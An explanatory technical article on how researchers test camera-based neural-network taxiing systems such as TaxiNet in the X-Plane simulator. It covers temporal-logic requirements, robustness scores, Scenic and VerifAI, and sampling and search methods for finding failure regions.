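# Testing camera-based neural networks for aircraft taxiing in simulation: finding failures, diagnosing them and meeting certification requirements

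## The taxiing system and what its tests look for

Taxiing is an aircraft's movement on the ground under its own power, between the gate and the runway or along the runway. Pilots normally steer by eye, following a painted centerline. According to Boeing (2025), ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities. Engineers have been looking for ways to automate the steering. One experimental approach uses a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numbers to fit examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centerline from each image, and a conventional controller turns that estimate into a steering command.

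Taxiing is a small task that is easy to simulate, but a mistake can put an aircraft on the grass. Researchers have repeatedly used it to try out methods of checking neural networks. The main example is TaxiNet, which Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (CTE), the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline, and the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centerline. A short handwritten controller then computes a steering angle from these two estimates. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centerline.

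The sideways distance depends on which part of the aircraft one measures from. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) measures it from the nose wheel, while *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) measures it from the aircraft's long axis. The choice makes no difference when the aircraft is parallel to the line, but at a heading error of 10 degrees, two points five metres apart along the fuselage differ by 0.87 m in their distance from the line, more than half of what Boeing allowed.

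### Several systems under similar names

More than one network is called TaxiNet, and a result for one need not hold for another. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) already used the name for a network its authors trained on 40,000 simulated images. Fremont and colleagues received theirs from Boeing and call it "a simple prototype not intended for deployment". After first experimenting on Boeing's network, the team at Berkeley learned how Boeing had trained it, trained its own version and repeated all the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published numbers come from the Berkeley version.

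Networks for this job can be large. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) examines a runway centerline tracker from unnamed industrial collaborators that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Networks of that size are hard to analyse mathematically, so Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built a very small one for *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to greyscale and divided it into an 8-by-16 grid. Each box in the grid became one pixel, set to the average of the box's 16 brightest pixels, which is presumably a good way to preserve white paint. They then shifted all the values so that their mean was 0.5, which helps the network work under different lighting. The network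 has only 32 units in its hidden layers.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls the network on images of this size TinyTaxiNet. The name is worth keeping because other papers distinguish the versions less clearly. *SAVER* (2024) calls the same kind of benchmark TaxiNet. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a different TaxiNet, with images of 27 by 54 pixels, and credits the dataset to NASA.

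NASA researchers have also studied a system called ACT, for Autonomous Center Line Tracking. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues describe a design very like TaxiNet's, with a wing camera, a network that estimates CTE and heading error, and a proportional controller, whose command grows in proportion to the estimated error. They attribute ACT to an "industrial partner", and one of them worked at Boeing Research & Technology, but they do not identify ACT with TaxiNet, so findings about ACT are best read as evidence about a similar system. In more recent Boeing trials, a Cessna Caravan taxied along a runway at a NASA facility in California with its pilots largely hands off the controls. The same caution applies to these trials, because Boeing's account mentions neither TaxiNet nor a neural network.

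In most of these taxiing tests, the aircraft follows the centerline of a runway rather than a taxiway. Julian and colleagues refer to a taxiway, but their simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. Because a runway is straight and wide, following its centerline is weak evidence that a system can handle the turns, junctions and narrower pavement on the way from the gate.

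### How the aircraft moves and steers

For hand calculation, and for mathematical proofs, researchers replace the aircraft with two equations. Let p be the sideways position in metres, positive on one side of the line and negative on the other, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. Over a short time step Δt,

p becomes p + v Δt sin θ

θ becomes θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the taxi speed, 5 m/s, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 m. By the first equation, an aircraft that points away from the line drifts away from it. By the second, a turned nose wheel swings the heading round. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the steering law that usually goes with these equations:

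φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

The hats mark the network's estimates, as opposed to the true values. Cai and colleagues advance the motion in steps of 0.05 seconds but update the steering only once a second, so the aircraft rolls five metres on each estimate. (Julian and colleagues used a different law, 0.015 times the position plus 0.008 times the heading, whose output is a rudder command and not an angle. The two sets of numbers are not interchangeable.)

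The steering law works in degrees, though its users do not always say so. An aircraft 5 m off the line with a heading error of 10 degrees gets a steering angle of −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, which is sensible for a nose wheel. In radians, the position term alone would be more than half a turn. The motion equation for θ gives radians, and Akinwande and colleagues list the heading in radians, so anyone combining the two equations has to convert. In this example, the aircraft turns by about 8 degrees in the first second. By then it still points slightly outward and has drifted another half metre from the line, but the next few corrections bring it back.

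All this assumes that the estimates are right. If the network instead reports the position with a constant error of b metres, so that p̂ = p + b, but gets the heading right, the aircraft settles off the centerline. It stops drifting only when its heading error is zero, and it stops turning only when the steering angle is zero. Under these two conditions the steering law reduces to −0.74 (p + b) = 0, so p = −b. The aircraft therefore ends up travelling parallel to the centerline, b metres from it on the side opposite to the error. With a bias above 1.5 m, it violates a 1.5 m requirement however well the controller works.

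The breach can take several seconds. In the equations, an aircraft that starts exactly on the line with a bias of 2 m passes 1.5 m from the line between the eighth and ninth second, after rolling more than 40 m. A constant error in the heading estimate has a similar effect. Each degree moves the resting position by 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 m, so a bias of a little over 2.5 degrees is enough to break the requirement by itself. Accumulating past errors in the controller, a standard way of removing a lasting offset, does not help. The industrial tracker in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* has such a controller, but it can accumulate only the errors that the network estimates, and at p = −b the estimated error is zero.

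The same arithmetic explains why the average error over a set of images is a poor guide to how well the aircraft will steer. Steering depends on whether errors persist from one image to the next, which an average over separate images doesn't measure. A network could be wrong by 1 m on every image, with the sign of the error flipping each time. Each correction would largely undo the one before, and the aircraft would stay within about ten centimetres of the line. A second network could be exactly right on 95% of the test images and wrong by 4 m, always toward the same side, on the 5% that come from late afternoon. Its average error would be 0.2 m, a fifth of the first network's, but in late afternoon it would hold the aircraft 4 m off the centerline. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a root-mean-square error of 0.921 for its version of the network, which is compatible with either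 kind of behaviour.

A taxiing aircraft's path determines what its camera sees. A small error near the centerline moves the aircraft to a position from which the next image looks different, and if the training data held few images from such positions, the next error may be larger. Because the images in a test set are fixed, only a closed-loop test, in which the network's estimate steers the aircraft and so determines the next image, can expose this problem.

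### What the simulator supplies

Nearly all the closed-loop work uses X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator with detailed graphics. It renders the image the wing camera would capture and computes how the aircraft responds to steering. Its model of the aircraft's motion is much fuller than the two equations above, which omit wind and tyre slip. In the ACT experiments of He and colleagues, an open interface written by NASA carries rudder and throttle signals into X-Plane and lets the tester set system and environmental parameters. The simulator also supplies the aircraft's true position and heading, which would take separate, accurate instruments to measure on a real airfield.

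The true position provides the right answers for training and lets a program score each run without a human observer. It can also replace the network's estimates. When Fremont and colleagues fed the true values to the TaxiNet controller and repeated the runs that had failed, every run met the requirement. The controller was therefore adequate for those conditions, and the failures came from the network's estimates. However, X-Plane often provides both the training and the test images, so a good score in it doesn't show how the network would perform with a real camera.

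### Falsification, accuracy and proof

Falsification is a search for a case in which a system breaks its stated requirement. For a taxiing system, the tester chooses a starting position, a time of day and the weather, lets the network steer, and checks the aircraft's path against the requirement. The tester can choose these conditions at random or use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. A run that breaks the requirement is called a counterexample. One counterexample is enough to show that the system does not always meet the requirement, but no number of successful runs can show that it always does.

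Before their main experiments, Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations of their small network under four kinds of cloud, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm, with the aircraft starting up to 5 m from the centerline. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.287 m from the centerline and never more than 1.015 m. They did not conclude that the controller was safe, because real pavement has skid marks, puddles and spots of paint. They then searched for small disturbances of the images that would steer the aircraft away from the centerline, and found sequences that did.

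They also distinguish safety from local robustness, the property that small pixel changes to one image change the network's output only slightly. Existing tools can check this for small networks. The check is stronger than a test-set score because it covers every disturbance up to a given size, but it applies to only one image at a time. A network could be stable around each image of a sunny afternoon and still be wrong by 2 m on all of them.

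A formal proof covers every case in a stated set, including those that nobody simulated, but it requires a mathematical description of the set. This is easy to write for positions and headings. For images, as Cai and colleagues point out, there is no known way to write down everything a camera might see from a given position, and existing proofs replace the camera with a learned model.

A related problem, in which a car must brake before it reaches a stationary vehicle, shows how far a search can fall short of a proof. Cai and colleagues divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each, with a learned model in place of the camera. They found failures in 3,463 cells, proved another 2,669 safe and could not decide the remaining 3,868. Akinwande and colleagues later settled every cell, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. The random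 simulations had missed only one unsafe cell, but before the second study nobody could have identified it among the 3,868 undecided ones. This is why a cell without known failures counts as undecided until someone has a proof.

The failures a search finds also depend on how the tester defines failure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* distinguishes a functional objective, keeping the cross-track and heading errors within set bounds, from a safety objective, not running off the side of the runway. Boeing's 1.5 m limit is a functional bound. Julian and colleagues counted a run as failed only when the aircraft was more than 10 m from the centerline. An aircraft that settles 2 m from the centerline therefore violates Boeing's bound but does not fail under Julian and colleagues' criterion, so failure rates from the two studies cannot be compared directly.

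## Writing the requirement and the test conditions

Before a computer can check the requirement "stay within 1.5 m of the centerline", the tester has to define what it means at every moment of a run. This includes deciding whether the limit applies from the first second, even if the aircraft starts 5 m off the line, and whether the aircraft may briefly exceed the limit. The tester also has to decide which starting positions, times of day and kinds of weather make a fair test. Fremont and colleagues wrote both sets of decisions in formal languages so that software could generate the tests and score them.

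### The requirement as a formula

For the requirement they used Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for how a quantity has to behave over time. It combines ordinary conditions, such as "CTE is at most 1.5 m", with operators that fix when a condition must hold. The operator □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". A range in seconds narrows the period, so ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". Boeing's requirement becomes

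φ_always = □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

This only suits tests that begin near the line. To get more variety, Fremont and colleagues started many runs up to 8 m away, and a run that starts more than 1.5 m away breaks the formula in its first instant. For these runs they used a weaker one:

φ_eventually = ◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft must be within 1.5 m of the line by 10 seconds into the run and stay there until the run ends.

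The absolute-value bars around CTE, which make it a distance on either side, are missing from the formulas as Fremont and colleagues printed them. They describe CTE as a left-right offset, which has a sign, so the printed version would accept an aircraft 30 m off the line on the negative side. The intended meaning is clear from a later tutorial by Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, which defines CTE as the distance from the centerline. A scoring program that applied the printed formulas to a signed CTE would count roughly half the failures as passes.

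The second formula is weaker than it may look. If the aircraft is inside the band from the eighth second to the end, it is also inside from the tenth second to the end, so the formula requires only that the aircraft be within 1.5 m from the tenth second onwards. In a 30-second run, only the last 20 seconds count. An aircraft that starts on the centerline, swings out 7 m and gets back by the ninth second passes. So does one that enters the band after three seconds, leaves it and returns in time, although a reader of the English sentence might think this forbidden. This seems acceptable because it allows recovery to be tested, but a pass under this formula is a much weaker result than a pass under Boeing's.

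### A score for each run

Both formulas are either true or false of a run, which gives a search algorithm little to work with. Fremont and colleagues therefore had their software compute a robustness score, ρ, which is positive if the requirement held, negative if it was broken, and larger in size the wider the margin. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with local robustness.) The translation from formula to score is mechanical. The condition becomes a margin, 1.5 − |CTE|. "At every moment" becomes the smallest value over the period, and "at some moment" becomes the largest:

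ρ_always = the minimum, over all times t, of 1.5 − |CTE(t)|

ρ_eventually = the maximum, over s from 0 to 10, of the minimum, over all t from s onwards, of 1.5 − |CTE(t)|

Starting the inner minimum later never lowers it, because it then covers fewer moments, so s = 10 always gives the largest value. The second score is therefore the smallest margin from the tenth second on.

A run might start 6 m from the line, come within 1.5 m by the eighth second, and drift out to 1.4 m at the twentieth second before returning. Its smallest margin is at the start, so it fails the "always" requirement with a score of 1.5 − 6 = −4.5 m. From the tenth second on, its smallest margin is at the drift, so it meets the "eventually" requirement with a score of 1.5 − 1.4 = +0.1 m.

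An earlier version of the paper by Fremont and colleagues leaves a minus sign out of the "always" score. It gives the score as the greatest deviation beyond 1.5 m, so this run would score +4.5 and pass comfortably. The published version adds the minus sign.

A larger positive score means the run would have to change more before it broke the requirement, as *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains for the same kind of score. This makes finding failures an optimisation problem, in which the software looks for the conditions with the lowest score. If runs at 1 pm, 2 pm and 3 pm score +1.2, +0.6 and +0.1, the obvious next test is 4 pm, because the scores are falling towards zero, a trend that pass/fail results would not show.

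The score has a maximum of 1.5, reached only if the aircraft stays exactly on the centerline, but it has no lower bound. Fremont and colleagues recorded values around −30, which means the aircraft was more than 31 m from the centerline. A few runs like that can put the average far below zero even if most runs pass, so their charts sensibly show medians.

The score also depends only on the worst moment of a run. A run that strays to 1.7 m for a fraction of a second and one that stays at 1.7 m for 20 seconds both score −0.2, though the second points to a lasting bias in the network's estimates and the first may be a brief deviation. The score is in metres only because the condition is. If a requirement also limited the heading error, the minimum would compare metres with degrees, and the tester would have to choose how many degrees are as bad as a metre.

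### Why pass rates under different limits don't compare

Other papers use different limits from Boeing's 1.5 m and the 10 m that Julian and colleagues used. In *A software architecture for autonomous taxiing of aircraft*, Zhang, Poupart-Lafarge and colleagues tested steering controllers in X-Plane with simulated GPS instead of a camera. They turned "cockpit over centerline", a rule for pilots in US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, into a limit of 1 m at all times. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) requires that the aircraft does not leave the runway and that the controller guides it towards the center, but gives no distance for the second requirement.

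The failure rate depends heavily on the chosen limit. In the first test campaign of Fremont and colleagues, 45% of runs broke the 1.5 m requirement, about five times the 9.1% that left the runway.

A list of scores would let readers recount the failures under a different limit, which they cannot do from a pass rate alone. Changing the limit from 1.5 m to 10 m, for example, adds 8.5 to every score, since only the first term of the margin changes.

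Even a shared limit would not be enough, because the starting conditions and the length of the run also affect the result. Zhang and colleagues tried starts up to 1 m from the line, with headings up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) to either side. Their limit is also 1 m, so an aircraft that starts 1 m out with its nose pointing further outward can hardly avoid crossing it, whatever the controller does. With no disturbance added, their simplest controller violated the limit from 61 of 441 starts (14%). These starts were all near the limit with the nose pointing outward, so part of the violation rate reflects the choice of starts.

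Their runs lasted three seconds, which is long enough to show whether a controller recovers from a bad start but too short to reveal a slow drift. The aircraft from the previous section, which had a 2 m position bias, is still less than half a metre off after three seconds, so it would pass the test with either the 1 m or the 1.5 m limit, even though it later exceeds both.

### A program that describes the tests

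Fremont and colleagues wrote the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language for describing the surroundings of a vehicle or robot. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each sample from it is one concrete scene. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, runs these scenes in a simulator, scores each run against the formula and stores the result.

Someone who doesn't know Scenic can still follow a taxiing program written in it. In a short version from Seshia and colleagues, the line `local_time = Range(6, 18)` draws a time between 6 am and 6 pm, with every time equally likely. The line `ego = Plane at Range(-8, 8) @ 0` places the aircraft under test, called the ego in Scenic, up to 8 m to either side of the centerline and 0 m along the runway.

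The full 2020 program varies six things: time of day, cloud type, amount of rain, sideways position, distance along the runway and heading. Each test sets all six, for example 2:20 pm, no clouds, no rain, 3 m left of the line, 870 m along the runway and nose 12 degrees to the right. The network then steers for 30 seconds. The program draws the time uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm, which roughly covers daylight. The ranges are also a first draft of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is meant to work, which regulators want stated explicitly.

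Weather is the most complicated part of the test conditions. X-Plane offers six cloud types, from clear to stormy, only some of which can occur with rain. Fremont and colleagues therefore wrote a joint distribution for clouds and rain, since drawing them separately could produce rain from a clear sky. With probability 2/3 there is no rain and all six cloud types are equally likely. Otherwise, the rain level is between 25% and 100%, and the program picks only from the cloud types that allow rain.

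This fixes how often each kind of sky appears. A clear sky appears in 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9 of runs, or about 440 out of 4,000. If three of the six types allow rain and share the rainy third equally, each of those appears twice as often as a clear sky. The testers chose these proportions, which aren't based on any airport's climate, so the overall pass rate applies only to this mixture of weather. Testing the same network with more clear skies would have given a different pass rate.

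The starting positions and headings are also drawn from uniform distributions. The aircraft starts up to 8 m left or right of the centerline, up to 2,000 m along the runway and up to 30 degrees off the runway's direction. At 5 m/s, the taxi speed in several other studies, a 30-second run covers only 150 m, so varying the starting distance lets the full set of runs cover most of the runway.

Fremont and colleagues chose these ranges so that a successful run would stay on the runway throughout, and so that the aircraft could always reach the line within 10 seconds. Without the second condition, some failures would show only that the test was impossible. But whether the aircraft can recover from a given start depends on the controller. With the steering law that Cai and colleagues give for the small networks, and perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 8 m from the line and parallel to it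 comes within 1.5 m just before 10 seconds. If it starts 8 m away with its nose pointing 30 degrees outward, it first drifts to about 10 m and is still nearly 3 m away at 10 seconds, so the run would fail even with nothing wrong in the network. Boeing's controller evidently does better, since it passed every rerun with true positions. Anyone who uses the 2020 test space for another system should first check that its controller also passes with true positions.

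### Rejected samples and outside search

Another way to exclude impossible scenes is to discard every sample that breaks a stated rule. Scenic does this for what Seshia (2020) calls hard constraints, such as a rule that two objects may not overlap. If a scene breaks a rule, Scenic samples another scene.

Rejecting impossible combinations can change the probabilities without the tester noticing. Suppose a tester asks for rain in a third of runs, draws the cloud type separately from six types with equal probability, and rejects rain under the three types that don't allow it. This removes half of the rainy draws, or a sixth of all draws. The remaining rainy draws are also a sixth of the original total, but only five sixths of that total is left, so rain now falls in a fifth of the runs instead of a third. A joint distribution avoids this because the program never draws the impossible combinations.

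Rejection also causes problems when an algorithm chooses the tests. A Scenic program originally had a fixed distribution, so results from earlier runs could not influence later ones. Fremont and colleagues extended the language with external parameters, whose values come from a separate search algorithm. The software gets these values first, then samples everything else as usual. In their example, a program picks the colours of two cars at random from a realistic distribution, while an optimiser sets the distance between them. For taxiing, an optimiser could set the time of day while the program samples the weather at random.

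Such an algorithm needs a score for every point it proposes. If Scenic rejects a point, no simulation runs, so there is no score. Reporting a low score would steer the search towards impossible scenes, and a high one would wrongly mark nearby points as safe. By default, the software returns a special value meaning "rejected", which each algorithm has to handle.

When an algorithm that favours failures chooses a parameter's values, the share of failing runs no longer estimates how often failures occur under the original distribution. The runs are still good evidence that failures exist.

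### What the set-up can hide

Fremont and colleagues set the lower bound for rain at 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw rain only from about that value upwards. Had they let the amount run from 0 to 100%, about a quarter of their "rainy" runs would have shown the network a dry runway. Any effect of rain would have looked weaker than it was, and the network would have appeared to handle drizzle well, although no image contained any. The short program in the tutorial of Seshia and colleagues lists rain from 0 to 99%, so anyone who starts from it may have this problem. Raising the lower bound removes the false data, but light rain remains untested. The simulator gives no error for these settings, so the only way to catch the problem is to look at the images.

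A search can find only failures that depend on the parameters it varies or that occur at the values it holds fixed. In their study of cars, Fremont and colleagues say that the Scenic program usually covers some of the simulator's parameters, while the others keep one value throughout the experiment. Wind, the date and other traffic are not among the six taxiing parameters. The date matters because it determines how high the sun stands at a given hour. If the simulated day was in June, four thousand runs contain no low winter sun at noon, and no algorithm could discover that the network fails under one.

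The taxiing study began with more than six parameters. Fremont and colleagues wrote an X-Plane add-on that painted a tire mark on the runway, with parameters for its position and appearance, but removed it after tests showed a negligible effect. Testing a factor before dropping it is better than never including it, but the negligible effect was shown only for the network they tested. A retrained network may respond to different features of the image, and tests without the tire mark would not reveal whether it had become sensitive to such marks.

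The results table holds one score for each choice of parameters, as if those parameters fully determined the run. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not true of X-Plane. They ran the same grid of 441 starts, without added disturbances, once for each of two search tools. For one controller, 58 starts led to a violation the first time and 69 the second. Neither tool had any parameters to choose in these runs, so the difference presumably comes from the simulator or from noise in its simulated GPS signal. A score of +0.1 could well turn negative on a second run, so runs that score near zero are worth repeating before calling them passes or counterexamples.

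### The link to X-Plane and later versions

VerifAI and X-Plane run as separate programs that exchange messages. VerifAI sends the chosen values to a small program inside X-Plane, which sets up the scene, runs the test and sends back the data needed for the score. This program uses X-Plane Connect, a NASA plug-in that gives access to X-Plane's "datarefs", named values for things like the aircraft's position and the weather. Fremont and colleagues made all the datarefs available to Scenic, so a tester can put a distribution on any of them and choose which to leave out. They also converted the coordinates so that positions in Scenic are measured along and across the runway. This lets a tester write "8 m left of the centerline" without having to include trigonometry in every program.

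Both tools have changed since 2020. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) added support for scenes in which other vehicles act and react during the run. VerifAI can also now run several simulations at once and check several requirements in order of priority. For taxiing, a tester could rank staying on the runway above the 1.5 m limit and search for violations of both in one campaign.

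*3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) added three-dimensional geometry to Scenic. Earlier versions treated objects as flat outlines and could not place a robot vacuum under a table, because the two outlines overlap. Scenic 3.0 also accepts more complex rules about how a scene unfolds over time, including nested ones such as "eventually always". Scenic uses these rules to decide which runs are valid, and rejects those that break them. If the 1.5 m requirement were written as one of these rules, the tester would lose every counterexample. As a requirement on the system, it belongs in VerifAI, which scores failed runs and keeps them. The examples in VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* store failed runs in an "error table", separate from the safe ones.

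The original taxiing program needs editing before it will run in a current version of Scenic. In 2020, `(-8, 8)` meant a random number between −8 and 8. According to the release notes, version 2.0 replaced this with `Range(-8, 8)`, and `(-8, 8)` became a pair of numbers, as in Python. Version 3.0 requires the word `new` before each object a program creates.

The X-Plane link is still part of VerifAI, and Scenic's *Supported Simulators* still lists it for taxiing. The same page mentions support for traffic that moves and reacts in the links to several driving and robotics simulators, but not in the X-Plane link. Testing the network with a fuel truck crossing ahead might therefore require extending the link first.

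## Finding failing conditions and the regions they form

Once software can generate test conditions and score each run, the tester has to choose carefully which conditions to simulate, because runs take time. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, puts one run of ACT, the centerline tracker that NASA studied, at about three minutes, because X-Plane has to simulate the taxiing in real time. One computer can therefore complete 480 runs a day, and 4,000 runs take more than eight days.

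The right method also depends on the tester's goal. One counterexample is enough to prove that the system can break its requirement, but an engineer repairing the network needs to know the failure regions, which are connected ranges of conditions in which the system always or often fails. A method may find a first failure quickly but reveal little about these regions, or map them well but be slow to find the first failure.

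### Uniform random sampling

The simplest method is to draw every parameter at random from the ranges in the test program, run the simulation, record the score and repeat, without using earlier results to choose new parameters. Fremont and colleagues ran over 4,000 tests this way on the Berkeley team's own copy of TaxiNet. The aircraft met the "eventually" requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway altogether in 9.1%.

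Failures were so common that a cleverer search would have helped little. If a share p of runs fails, finding the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. Here that is between two and three runs, or 11 if only runway exits count as failures.

The other few thousand runs helped to find regions of failure, because the team could plot the scores against each parameter. One region stood out between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it. Scores there fell to around −30. That stretch contains 7.5% of the possible starting positions, or about 300 of 4,000 runs. If more than half of those runs ended off the runway, as the low scores suggest, this region accounted for at least two fifths of all the runway exits.

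The average number of random samples needed to find a failure depends only on the share of runs that fail. If that share stays the same, going from six parameters to twelve doesn't change the number, whereas a grid would need far more points. Random sampling is not enough when failures are rare. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for cases where a network for the same task failed because it mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline. Random search needed an average of 145 runs to find each one.

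For a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once, a tester needs about 430 runs. At three minutes each, these take most of a day, which is still practical. For a failure that occurs in one run in a million, the tester needs about three million runs, which would take about 17 years on one computer.

### Even spacing with a Halton sequence

Random points cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. A Halton sequence avoids this with a fixed rule. The tester writes the run number in binary, reverses the digits and puts them after a binary point. Run 1 gives 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. Run 2 is 10 in binary, which gives 0.01, or 1/4. Run 3 gives 3/4 and run 4 gives 1/8. Each new point falls in one of the larger remaining gaps.

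For a day from 6 am to 6 pm, the rule places the first seven runs at noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am, 1:30 pm, 10:30 am and 4:30 pm, leaving no gap longer than an hour and a half. If the seven times were drawn at random, the largest gap would be about four hours on average, so the runs could miss a failure that lasts all afternoon. A second parameter uses the same rule in base 3, starting with 1/3, 2/3 and 1/9, so that the two parameters do not vary together.

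Fremont and colleagues used Halton sampling when they suspected that the network had trouble with afternoon light. They fixed the weather and the aircraft's position, varied only the time of day, and got an even spread of times from relatively few runs. Halton sampling is best suited to specific questions like this one, with only one or two parameters to vary.

Halton sampling works less well when there are many parameters and few runs. The fifth and sixth parameters use bases 11 and 13, so in the first ten runs their values rise together, from 1/11 to 10/11 and from 1/13 to 10/13. Those runs never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. Longer sequences fill in the missing combinations, but they still sample safe conditions as densely as dangerous ones.

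### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method uses earlier results to shift the tests towards failure. It begins with an ordinary probability distribution over the conditions and draws a batch of tests from it. It then keeps the runs with the lowest scores, moves the distribution towards the conditions of those runs, and draws the next batch from the new distribution. (The name comes from a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With simple bins, minimising it amounts to copying the shares found among the bad runs.)

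As an invented example, suppose a tester divides a 2,000 m runway into five equally probable bins, runs 100 tests and keeps the 20 worst. Each bin's new probability is the average of its old probability and its share of those 20 tests.

| Distance along the runway | Old probability | Share of the 20 worst runs | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 3 runs, 15% | 17.5% |
| 400–800 m | 20% | 1 run, 5% | 12.5% |
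| 800–1,200 m | 20% | 1 run, 5% | 12.5% |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 14 runs, 70% | 45% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 1 run, 5% | 12.5% |

In the next batch, about 45 of 100 tests will start between 1,200 and 1,600 m, compared with 20 in the first. Averaging with the old probabilities slows the process, but without it, the probability for a bin that happened to have no bad run in the first batch would drop to zero, and the search would never test that bin again.

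Fremont and colleagues applied the method to a retrained version of their network, which still violated the requirement in about 18% of random runs. After around 1,200 runs, the distribution gave about 79% of the probability to starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% to 1,200–1,400 m and 5% to the first 200 m, leaving only about 1% for all other distances. A uniform distribution would give each 200 m bin 10%. The network performed worst in the three stretches that received the most probability, and the search found them without being directed to the runway intersection.

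The learned distribution is itself a Scenic program that produces failing conditions on demand, which is useful for making training images. An engineer who already suspects which conditions cause failures can start the search from a distribution that favours them.

The method is useful when failures are too rare for random sampling to find enough of them, but common enough for the first batches to indicate where they lie. The first batch doesn't need to contain an actual failure, because the method can start from the worst fifth of its tests. A simple version that updates each parameter separately has trouble with combinations. At 8 am in the random campaign, the network did worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. Separate updates could lead the method to favour both times and both skies, and half of its tests would then fall on the two combinations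 that the network handles better.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization makes better use of each run by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. The model predicts a score for every condition and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near conditions already tested and grows with distance from them. A formula combines the predicted score and the uncertainty to choose the next condition. The software tests that condition, adds the result to the model and repeats.

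A common formula subtracts twice the uncertainty from the prediction, and the search tests the condition with the lowest result. Suppose the model predicts a score of +0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.1 for a start at 2 pm, and +0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.6 for a start at 5 pm. The formula gives +0.1 for 2 pm and −0.4 for 5 pm. The search therefore tests 5 pm, even though its predicted score is better, because a failure there is more plausible given what the tester knows so far. If the run scores +0.9, the uncertainty around 5 pm shrinks and 2 pm becomes the better condition to test next.

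This method suits a tester who can run only tens or hundreds of simulations and varies a few numerical parameters. The standard model assumes that similar conditions have similar scores. That is reasonable for the time of day, less so for cloud types, and wrong at the edge of a runway intersection, where the score drops by about 30 m over a short distance. The method also searches only for the lowest score. Once it has found the intersection, sampling a region with scores around −1 doesn't help it find a lower one, even though the aircraft breaks Boeing's requirement there too.

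### How much the search tool matters

Two taxiing experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how much a search's result can depend on the software used. In their GPS-based tests, the team gave two falsification tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, up to 100 attempts from each of the 441 starts to find measurement errors that would push the aircraft more than 1 m off the centerline. The errors could reach 0.5 m in position and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in heading.

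For the simplest controller, S-TaLiRo found a violation from 45.8% of the starts, and Breach found one from every start. Starts that failed without any added error account for only 13 or 14 percentage points of each figure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Breach did better because it first tries extreme cases, in which the errors stay at their maximum or switch between the two extremes, whereas S-TaLiRo searched at random.

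The controller's steering formula supports this explanation. It adds 0.1 times the position to 5 times the heading. A constant heading error of 0.1 radians therefore has the same effect as a position error of 5 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 5 m, so the controller will steer toward a line far outside the 1 m limit. Random errors that keep changing sign largely cancel out. A tester who knows how the controller works can guess which errors to try first, and a constant bias is a good candidate in almost any steering system.

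The two tools also gave different results for which controller was best. Under S-TaLiRo, a controller that plans five steps ahead looked safest, with violations from 19.3% of the starts. Under Breach, every controller failed from every start except one that plans two steps ahead, which failed from 79.1%. When the team halved the permitted errors, the five-step controller did best under both tools. A low failure rate in a search may therefore mean a good controller or a weak search, and running a second tool is an easy way to tell which. Neither tool took noticeably longer than the other here.

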